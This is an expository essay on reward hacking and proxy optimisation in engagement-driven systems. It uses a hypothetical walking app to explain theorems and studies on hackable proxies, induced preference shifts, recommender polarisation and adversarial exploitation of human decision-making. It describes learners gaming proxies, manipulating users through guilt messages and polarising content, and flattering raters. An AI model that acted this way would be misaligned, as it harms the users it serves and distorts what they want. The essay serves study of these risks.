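| 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 |
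| 3 | 21 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | −7.5 |

Engagement and Ruth's benefit both rise up to two prompts. Her benefit then falls, while engagement keeps rising until it peaks at five prompts, where she would be better off without the app. The fifth prompt adds only 1 unit of engagement and reduces her benefit by 7.5 units, but a learner rewarded for engagement will still send it.

A careful company might first run a pilot that randomly assigns users to zero, one or two prompts a day and surveys them to measure the benefit. Average engagement and average benefit would have a correlation of 0.98 across the three groups, which looks like strong support for the proxy. But a straight line fitted to the three benefit figures predicts a benefit of 15.5 at five prompts a day, when the true figure is −7.5.

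Fitting a curve to the pilot's three averages would not help much. If each average has a standard error of 1, the curve's prediction at five prompts has a standard error of 19, which is too large to distinguish a large benefit from a large harm. Manheim and Garrabrant call this problem "model insufficiency", where the same relationship holds throughout but a limited range of observations doesn't reveal its shape. A trial that went up to five prompts would reveal it, but only if the company still measured benefit. If the company measured only engagement, five prompts would look best.

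### What two theorems establish

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy could make things worse. Let $J_1$ be the expected discounted proxy reward of a policy and $J_2$ its expected discounted true reward. The two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

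Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. In the example above, engagement is unhackable among the schedules in the pilot, but it becomes hackable once the app is allowed to send three prompts.

A proxy reward can omit something a person values and still be unhackable, meaning that it never ranks a worse choice above a better one. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is not, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

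This safety disappears when policies can choose actions at random in any proportion. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same score. Suppose the planning message is worth 3 to Ruth, the encouraging message 2 and silence 0, and the proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0. Both measures put the three options in the same order. But tossing a coin each noon between planning and silence averages 1.5 on both measures, while always sending encouragement scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 2 to Ruth. The proxy therefore ranks the coin toss above encouragement, although encouragement is better for Ruth.

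The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It still applies if the designers limit the app to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. It would also apply under limits on probabilities like those in HeartSteps, because they leave a continuous range of policies. For a finite list of policies that differ in behaviour, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the step count may not be one.

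In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make stronger assumptions and reach a stronger conclusion. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but a shared constraint, such as the hours in Ruth's day, forces trade-offs. The system increases the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

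One example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality, which start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, so a reviewer who checked at that point would see an improvement. If no attribute can go below zero, utility then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

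Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general theorem is that, for any level of utility, however low, optimising a fixed incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility to that level or below if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that going far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the feasible states above each level of utility must form a closed and bounded set. Diminishing returns and rising costs are typical reasons for this to hold.

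Neither theorem gives the size of the harm in practice. Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as hackable even if the true reward falls by a tiny amount, or if the learner would never find the policy that lowers it. They warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a more modest guarantee that only compares a reference policy with the best policy under the repaired reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what happens in the limit, but a 90-day programme with one message a day may end long before reaching it. Ruth can also mute the app, which limits her losses if she notices them in time.

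### Users who want two things at once

Both theorems assume that the person has one true reward, which the proxy captures badly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers people whose own preferences conflict. The paper compares a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

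Suppose Ruth's app adds a feed of other people's walks. In the model, each item appeals to her impulsive side with probability $p$, and she then moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise her considered side decides whether to stay. After each item, her considered side remains interested with probability $q$. While it is interested, an item is worth $\bar v$ on average, and every item costs $W$, the value of what she could be doing instead. If she opens the feed, her expected net utility and the expected number of items she views are

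$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items she views while interested, and the second covers those she views only on impulse, after she has had enough. If the expected utility is negative, she does not open the feed.

Let $\bar v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$. With $p=0$, Ruth views five items and gains 5 units of utility. With $p=0.5$ she views six and gains 4, and with $p=5/6$ she views ten and gains nothing. If $p$ rises further, she stops opening the feed, and engagement drops from ten items to none. A platform that adjusts $p$ to maximise viewing will therefore choose $p=5/6$, where she still opens the feed but gains nothing from it.

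More viewing can also be good for her. If the platform instead keeps $p$ at 0 and raises $q$ to 0.9 by offering content that interests her for longer, she again views ten items but gains 10 units. Both changes produce the same session length, so the platform cannot use session length to tell which change it has made.

The two changes often occur together, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose $\bar v$ is $2+p$. Ruth's utility then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as $p$ approaches 0.55, and falls to zero at about 0.9, where her viewing peaks. As in the prompt example, the proxy is a good guide only up to a point.

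The platform in this model wants its users to be happy, so the damage comes entirely from treating what they do as what they prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the considered side's preferences are the person's actual ones. They also assume that Ruth can accurately predict what a visit will be worth, so the feed never leaves her worse off than staying away. If she tended to underestimate how long she would scroll, the feed could leave her worse off.

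### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Real platforms seldom record both what people engage with and what they say they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected users' stated preferences themselves. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter (now X) at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both sets, mixed together in random order.

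The table gives the differences between the engagement-based and chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement-based tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they worsened readers' feelings about that side by 0.17 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues cite internal Twitter experiments in which this ranking increased the time people spent on the site. So for political tweets, the ranking did well on observed choice but badly on stated preference.

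The researchers simulated a ranking by stated preference by selecting, from each person's roughly twenty tweets, the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore bring its own problems. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, proposes using stated preferences alongside engagement rather than in place of it.

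The audit recorded a single moment, so it cannot show lasting harm. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups. Their own sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The algorithm also influenced the chronological tweets, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. The engagement advantage may also vary. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) cites a seven-week experiment on X in which a chronological feed had only a mild and statistically insignificant effect on engagement. Twitter's ranking predicted engagement with each tweet, so the audit tests engagement as a proxy but does not test reinforcement learning.

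### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

People rated the engagement-based tweets slightly higher overall, which supports the common objection that every practical measure is imperfect and many still work well. PEARL's reward, daily steps relative to a person's usual count, doesn't account for sore knees or missed lunches. But someone who sits most of the day is unlikely to be worse off if the messages get them to walk another 150 steps.

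Theory partly supports the objection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that raising the proxy also raises true utility near the starting point, provided that the proxy covers the attributes that matter most there and the system sacrifices other attributes only to improve the proxy. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. They also report an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine simulated settings and observed hacking in five.

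The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on the kind of error it contains. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the measured score as the goal plus an error. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, selecting for ever higher scores continues to improve the goal. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4 and an independent error has a variance of 1, options that score above a high threshold $m$ have an average goal value of about $0.8m$. The correlation between score and goal among the top options still shrinks towards zero, so a designer who looked only at that correlation would be alarmed needlessly.

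In their other case, extreme errors are much more common, and large errors tend to occur where the goal's value is low. Selecting for higher scores then pushes that value towards its minimum. A message that falsely told Ruth her heart was in danger could have this kind of error, because the fear that made it harmful might also make her take a very long walk.

The more messages a system tries, the more likely it is to find such a message. Suppose benefit and error each have a standard deviation of 1, and the app sends whichever message scores highest. The best of 12 ordinary messages has an average benefit of about 1.15, and the best of 10,000 about 2.7, so trying more messages helps. Now suppose that one message in 1,000 exploits a flaw, scoring 10 while harming Ruth by 5. A random set of 12 has only about a 1% chance of containing one, but a set of 10,000 almost certainly does, and the app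 will choose it, so optimising the same proxy more strongly ends up harming her.

A small bank of vetted messages, like PEARL's, limits the algorithm's search. Staff can read all 155 messages and remove any that frighten or shame people. If a language model writes a new message for Ruth every day, nobody can read all the possibilities in advance, and training the model on her step counts would move it towards wording that no reviewer had considered. Scoring the messages with a second model would add another proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a scoring model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long, so optimising against it makes answers longer without making them better.

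The bank's protection comes from the reviewers, not from the theorem about finite lists, because an app that can send 155 messages with any probabilities has infinitely many policies. Vetting each message also doesn't limit how often the app sends it. In the prompt example, all five daily prompts could politely suggest a walk, and Ruth would still be worse off than with no prompts. Reviewers would have to assess the schedule as well as the wording, using a measure of benefit that includes her lunch.

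## Rewards that can be raised by changing what a person wants

A designer might try to include Ruth's lunch in the reward by having the app ask her every Sunday how good her week was. The app would then learn from her ratings instead of her steps. Her ratings may rise because her weeks improve, but they may also rise because the app has changed what she wants, a change called a preference shift.

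Suppose Ruth uses the app for ten weeks. If it leaves her wants alone, she values each week at 5. The app could instead spend the first week sending guilt messages, such as "You let yourself down today". She values that week at 0, but the messages turn her into a streak-lover, who hates to break a run of noon walks and values each of the nine later weeks at 9. When she signed up, she would have valued each of those nine weeks, with their hurried lunches, at −2.

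| Whose values count | Wants left alone | One week of guilt messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is in each week | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × 9 = 81 |
| Ruth as she was at the start | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × (−2) = −18 |

An app that adds up the Sunday ratings will favour guilt, which scores 81 against 50 for the alternative. By Ruth's original preferences, guilt would score −18 and the alternative 50. Every rating is sincere, so this result does not depend on measurement error.

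A system can also raise satisfaction by lowering a person's hopes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical woman who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it earns more reward by soothing her worries about health than by continually encouraging good habits, so she ends up content with fast food. Ruth's app could similarly raise her ratings by persuading her that the hill to her sister's house doesn't matter.

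### Four premises and the objections to them

The general argument has four premises:

1. The reward depends on what the person wants.
2. The system's actions affect what the person wants.
3. The learner counts later rewards as well as immediate ones.
4. The learner can find actions that change the person's wants in ways that bring more reward.

If the extra reward also exceeds the reward lost in producing the change, the learner will favour those actions, even if nobody intended it to. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) studied simulated recommenders with rewards designed to shift political beliefs, but in Ruth's case the designers only asked for high ratings.

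The first premise still applies when the reward is a physical fact, such as a step count, because Ruth's steps depend on whether she wants to walk, and the app can gain by changing that. A designer could instead score every week by a fixed record of Ruth's original preferences. This would rule out the guilt messages in the example, but it causes other problems, which are covered in the comparison of objectives below.

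Small effects on what a person wants can accumulate. This matters because the usual objection to the second premise is that the influence is too weak. PEARL's random messages may have had no effect even on step counts, so a noon message may seem unlikely to change what Ruth cares about. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models how effects accumulate by representing a person's tastes and each item of content as arrows. The person's liking for an item is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each item the person likes pulls their tastes towards it, and each item they dislike pushes them away.

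Suppose a person's liking for an item starts at 0.50, and seeing the item once raises it only to 0.52. In the model, 30 repetitions raise it to 0.93. A recommender therefore hardly needs to discover what people like best, because it can repeat something they like slightly until they like it a lot. Dean and Morgenstern show that a suitable mix of items can instead keep preferences close to where they started, if the available content is varied enough.

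They assumed this pull in their model rather than measured it. They also cite evidence that people quickly get bored with similar content, which would work in the opposite direction. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders cause unwanted preference shifts in practice. The second premise is plausible, but how much it matters for a particular app would have to be measured.

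The third premise fails for a contextual bandit, which ignores later rewards, and it can also fail for a learner that doesn't look far enough ahead. Over two weeks, using guilt gives a total reward of 9 and leaving Ruth alone gives 10, but over three weeks the totals are 18 and 15. In a ten-week programme with discounted rewards, guilt gives the higher total once the daily discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.92. The app would therefore leave her alone at $\gamma=0.9$ but use guilt at $\gamma=0.95$, though a designer choosing between these values might be thinking only about tiredness from prompts.

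Limited data weaken the fourth premise. To discover the strategy from Ruth alone, the app would have to send her guilt messages for a week and then connect them with ratings up to nine weeks later. Ten ratings from one person could not establish that connection. A company with 100,000 users has far more data. If its app tossed a coin for each user each day to choose between a guilt message and an ordinary one, about 780 users would receive seven guilt messages in a row in a given week. The company could then compare their later ratings with everybody else's. Restricting the app to vetted messages would prevent this discovery if the reviewers had removed guilt messages, but they might not object to a streak counter.

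### User tampering in a simulated recommender

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) makes a causal version of this argument. In the paper, "user tampering" means that a recommender manipulates people's opinions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement.

Click records don't show why people clicked. For example, two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A causal diagram of the system therefore needs a hidden variable for each person's interests.

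Once the diagram includes that variable, a recommendation can affect reward by two routes. In the direct route, which the designers intend, the person responds to the recommendation and the system collects the reward. In the indirect route, the recommendation changes the person's interests, which then affect how they respond to later recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can increase its expected reward by the indirect route. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had not affected interests.

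This definition covers more than harmful manipulation. A walking coach might start with very short walks because early success makes people want to walk further. Its policy would then exploit user tampering in this technical sense, even though most users would be pleased with the result.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why several remedies for reward tampering do not solve this problem. In reward tampering, a system interferes with the function that calculates its own reward. Here the system changes the person who clicks, while each click is still worth one point, so protecting the function does not protect the person. If a designer instead rewarded the system according to a model of the user's initial interests, someone who became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the system would still receive little political content.

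To test whether a learner would exploit such an opportunity, they simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user. Each time, it chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point if the user clicks. The five simulated users start with these click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
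| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans modelled one form of influence. When left-wing or right-wing users receive content from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on their own side's content later, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. This is based on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The recommender never observes the click probabilities, only how often it has recommended each source and how often the user has clicked. It uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state.

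The learned policy had three phases for the left-wing users. It spent most of the first quarter testing their response to left-wing and centrist content. In the second quarter, it mainly sent right-wing content, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it mainly sent left-wing content, which they now clicked on more often. Right-wing users received the reverse. The centrist, whom the recommender could not polarise, mostly received centrist content. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not part of the training.

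This can increase total expected clicks. Suppose that eight right-wing recommendations raise the strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing content from 0.40 to 0.75. Those eight get about 2.4 fewer expected clicks than left-wing content would have, but the higher probability adds 5.25 over the last 15 recommendations.

However, Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simpler rule, which chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then repeated whichever had the best click rate. It earned similar total rewards. They find this concerning, because training kept producing the polarising policy even though a safer one earned nearly as much. It also means an operator who ruled out deliberate polarisation might lose very little reward.

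The simulation supports the fourth premise by showing that, given enough training, an ordinary learning method can find and use an influence that nobody pointed out to it. It cannot support the second premise, because the researchers built the influence into the simulated users. They describe their environment as highly abstracted and call for simulations with more varied content, more complex users and more realistic effects.

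### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose checking a recommender for such effects before anybody uses it. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model infers each person's preferences and learns how they change. Designers can then use it to simulate how a new recommender would change people's preferences.

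They also need a way to decide which changes are suspect. Carroll and colleagues name two reference points that they regard as fairly safe, rather than trying to define a bad shift. One is the person's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the person would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. They call movement towards the latter a natural preference shift.

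The method then scores each item the person chooses from all three points of view. If $x_t$ describes the item, and $u_t$, $u_0$ and $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ are the person's current, initial and natural preferences, the training objective with equal weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\left(x_t^{\top}u_t+x_t^{\top}u_0+x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{nat}}\right)\right]$$

Each product is the item's value under one set of preferences. The first term alone measures ordinary engagement. The other two penalise induced shifts, because an item that appeals only to preferences the system has created scores badly on them. For Ruth, the app would score a streak week partly by her original preferences and partly by the preferences she would have had without the app.

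Carroll and colleagues simulated all the users in their experiment because they needed to know people's true preferences to check their method, and no real data set contains them. They represented preferences as directions on a circle and started the users near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. The users also tended to adopt preferences that suited the content they expected to see, an assumption adapted from an economic model.

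In the first test, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Preferences used to score the items | Immediate reward only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

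Without a penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement and moved users furthest, towards a single region of the circle. Judged by users' initial preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The penalty reversed this, but it reduced engagement by about 30% compared with unpenalised reinforcement learning, and by only about 8% compared with the recommender that maximised immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, though a company might find a 30% loss hard to accept.

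The scores in the last two rows improved partly because the penalised system was trained on those same scores. In a harder test, Carroll and colleagues checked whether the method would work without access to true preferences. They collected 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, trained the user model on 7,500 of them, and then trained new recommenders on that model. With the penalty, the recommender's true scores were 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43, close to those in the first test.

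The user model also ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the value of the unpenalised recommender's items to users under their natural preferences, giving 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. An operator who relied on that estimate would think that users would have mildly liked the recommendations if the system hadn't influenced them, when they would have disliked them. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing recommenders than for establishing that one is harmless.

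The method would also be harder to apply to real users because it assumes that designers know how preferences translate into choices, although it still performed well when that assumption was somewhat wrong. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which the incentive to shift preferences would lead a reinforcement learning system to do so, and they note that this will not be true of every real setting.

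### Whose preferences should count

The penalty treats any departure from the reference points as suspect, including one the person would welcome. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask what a system should maximise if it knows how people's preferences change. They extend the Markov decision process to a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

$$\langle\mathcal S,\Theta,\mathcal A,\mathcal T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle,\qquad \mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

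As before, $\mathcal S$ is the set of states and $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions. Each $\theta$ in the set $\Theta$ is a cognitive state, meaning everything in the person's mind that affects how they judge an outcome, including wants, beliefs and moods. $R_\theta$ is the person's reward function in cognitive state $\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal T$ gives the probabilities of the next state and the next $\theta$ after each action.

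A streak week is now worth 9 when $\theta$ is "streak-lover" and −2 when it is "original Ruth". If no policy is best for every $\theta$ the person could reach, the problem is normatively ambiguous, and designers have to decide whose judgement counts. They still have to decide this if they add $\theta$ to the ordinary state. Scoring each week by the current $\theta$, which produced the total of 81, means choosing the current Ruth as the judge.

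Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column of the table applies each one to the guilt example.

| Objective | Who judges each week | Guilt messages? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are that week | Yes | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person as they are at the end | Yes | Ignores how earlier selves judged it |
| Initial | The person as they were at the start | No | Can lock in the starting wants |
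| Natural shifts | The person they would have become without the system | No | Treats that path as the standard, even if it could be better |
| Constrained real-time | The current person, with no departure from the natural path allowed | No | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The current person, for the present week only | No | Misses later harm and later benefit |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Requires somebody to know the right version |
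| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | No | Often permits only inaction |

The answer for the final objective assumes that the streak-lover doesn't resent the guilt week when she looks back. ParetoUD requires that every version of the person find the policy at least as good as inaction, and that no other policy passing this test be better for one version without being worse for another. The guilt messages fail because the original Ruth objects to them. A planning message that improved the weeks for both versions of Ruth would pass.

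Six of the eight objectives can reject the guilt messages, but they have weaknesses that show up in other examples. Carroll and colleagues adapt one from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If he became one, he would hate it and value each period of that life at −10. A system that scores outcomes by his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there. Scoring by the initial self therefore does not remove the incentive to change a person, because getting what the initial self wants can change them. The natural-shifts objective fails in the same way, since without the system Derek would have kept his ambition.

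The initial objective can also lock in preferences that a person should be free to outgrow. Suppose Ruth already loved streaks when she installed the app, but would lose interest in them without reminders. The app would keep reminding her, even if she later said she preferred to stop.

Some of these objectives are close to what existing systems optimise. A recommender that learns from each click optimises something close to the real-time objective, because the person clicks according to their preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to optimising the final objective, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this can reward flattery.

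One defence of the real-time objective is that 81 is better than 50 if the ratings are correct. This assumes that a 9 from the streak-lover means as much as a 9 from the original Ruth, and that a life's value is the sum of its weeks. Each could also choose her ratings strategically. The original Ruth could rate the guilt week at −100 to prevent it, and the streak-lover could raise her own ratings in reply, with no natural point at which either should stop.

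Carroll and colleagues invented their examples and chose the numbers, so the examples prove only that each objective can fail. They do not show how often a real system would face such a conflict, or rule out that a designer could find an acceptable compromise for a particular app.

### Why a short horizon is not a complete cure

Guilt takes three weeks to produce a net gain in reward, so a designer could shorten the app's planning horizon to less than that. The app then cannot plan influence that takes longer than its horizon, and it has less time to make up any reward it loses through faster influence. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for cases with two sets of preferences, predictable transitions and no way to reverse the change. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, the change yields more total reward over a sufficiently long horizon.

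But some influence raises the reward immediately. Suppose the app's reward is Ruth's steps in the next half hour, and a guilt message sends her straight out for a walk. A bandit would send the message just to get those steps, and she would become a streak-lover as a side effect. In the 2022 simulation, the recommender that maximised only immediate reward also pushed users towards one region, though less strongly than reinforcement learning did.

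A system with a short horizon can also miss the delayed harms of influence. Misleading headlines bring clicks today but make readers distrust the site later. A system that looks further ahead can account for the lost trust, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding such clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also allow a system to discover habit-forming tactics that take weeks to work.

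Either lengthening or shortening the horizon may give the system an incentive to influence a person. In one constructed example, leaving the person alone earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, falling by 1 each step after that. Influence earns the higher total reward for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. A designer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the problem.

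The company can also restore a long horizon by accident. If it tries several versions of the app that each plan only for today, and keeps the one with the best three-month ratings, it selects for effects over three months.

### A programme that is meant to change wants

Leaving people's preferences alone cannot be the general solution, because some programmes are meant to change them. For example, a smoker might value each ordinary week at 5. The first week of a stop-smoking programme is miserable and worth 0 to her. Afterwards she no longer wants cigarettes and values each of the nine remaining weeks at 9. Before the programme, she would have valued those smoke-free weeks at −2.

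The numbers here are the same as in the guilt example. By her original preferences, stopping scores −18 and continuing scores 50, so the initial objective would rule out a change that she would later welcome. The natural-shifts objective would also rule it out if she would otherwise have kept wanting cigarettes. The constrained objective would rule out the change in her wants, and ParetoUD would rule out stopping because it is worse by her original preferences. The real-time and final objectives would favour stopping by 81 to 50, but they also favoured the guilt messages.

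Carroll and colleagues use two examples with identical structure to show that a rule based only on the model's numbers can't accept one and reject the other. In the first, a system draws a man into conspiracy theories that he originally wanted to avoid. In the second, an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman to work out. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would judge the two cases differently because of what the preferences are about and how the system changed them. The designers could prioritise the person's earlier preferences in one case and later preferences in the other, but they would have to base that choice on a judgement from outside the model.

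Part of the difficulty comes from treating the smoker's original view as fixed. People who join a stop-smoking programme usually have some wish to quit. If the smoker valued smoke-free weeks at 7 when she enrolled, her original self would favour the programme by 63 to 50, and she would still favour it at any value above about 5.6. The result could depend on whether the programme recorded her preferences on the evening she decided to quit or during a craving the next morning.

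She may also want to stop wanting cigarettes, while still expecting to dislike every week without them. A DR-MDP can represent this preference about her own preferences only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can evaluate changes in their preferences as well as the outcomes that follow. Ruth could then approve of an app that made her enjoy walking and reject one that made her afraid to miss a day, even if both led to the same walks and the same Sunday ratings.

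## Learning to exploit a person's weaknesses

A system can also raise its reward by finding the moments when a person is easiest to push. Exploitation here means steering a choice through a bias, a mood or a dependency without changing the person's preferences. The guilt messages changed what Ruth wanted by turning her into a streak-lover. If the app exploited her instead, she would still want her quiet lunches, but it would get her to go out anyway on a bad day.

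Exploiting a weakness can pay at once, whereas user tampering often pays only later, so even a contextual bandit can learn to do it.

### A good match that works only on bad days

Suppose the app adds a message from a cartoon dog that says, "I've been waiting for you all morning." Ruth finds it silly on ordinary days, when it adds no steps, but on lonely days it adds 400. The planning message adds 100 on either kind of day. The app can't measure loneliness, but it may record something that goes with it, such as late-night phone use. The bandit will then learn to send the dog's message after late nights.

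This appears in the log as successful personalisation, because the system has found which message works in which state. The log would look the same if the message had suggested a five-minute stroll when Ruth was tired and she had been glad of it.

Personalisation can also keep a message in use that would be dropped if everyone had to receive it. Suppose that, among 100,000 users, the dog adds 600 steps each for the loneliest 2% but irritates everyone else, who walk 20 fewer steps each. Sending it to everyone lowers the average by about 8 steps, but sending it only to the 2,000 loneliest users raises the average across all users by 12. A test of the personalised version would show a gain, with no loss for the other 98%.

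### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a program, the adversary, can find weaknesses in how people choose. Training the adversary directly on people would have taken too many rounds, so they trained it on a model of human players instead. They first recorded people playing simple games under ordinary conditions and trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of earlier events, to predict each person's next choice. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train the adversary to steer the network's choices. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

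| Game | People whose data trained the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the adversary's target 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a partner who repaid at random |

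In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, so it controlled only when they were available. In simulations against the network, it placed rewards behind the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to look there. Some simulated players tried the other square once, found nothing and went back to the target. The adversary then put a reward behind the square they had just left.

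Ruth's app could do something similar with badges. It could offer equal numbers for noon and evening walks, but make the evening badges available only on days when she was unlikely to go out after work. She would conclude that noon walks earn more badges, although she wanted the same things as before.

The tactics depended on how the player learned. In simulations, the adversary trained on human data got a standard Q-learning program to choose the target only 55% of the time, and an adversary trained on Q-learning got the model of people to choose it 58% of the time. Each did much better against the kind of learner it had trained on.

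The second game is closer to Ruth's tiredness. People had to press a key for a common symbol but not for a rare one, which made up a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could change the order of the symbols but had no access to anybody's responses. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, where earlier players had made more mistakes. This produced only about two extra errors per person. The comparison group also seems to have been the earlier players, in which case people were not randomly assigned to the two orders.

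In the investment game, each person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same model of human choice to train another adversary to make the two players' earnings equal. With 155 people, it produced a smaller gap than random repayment did.

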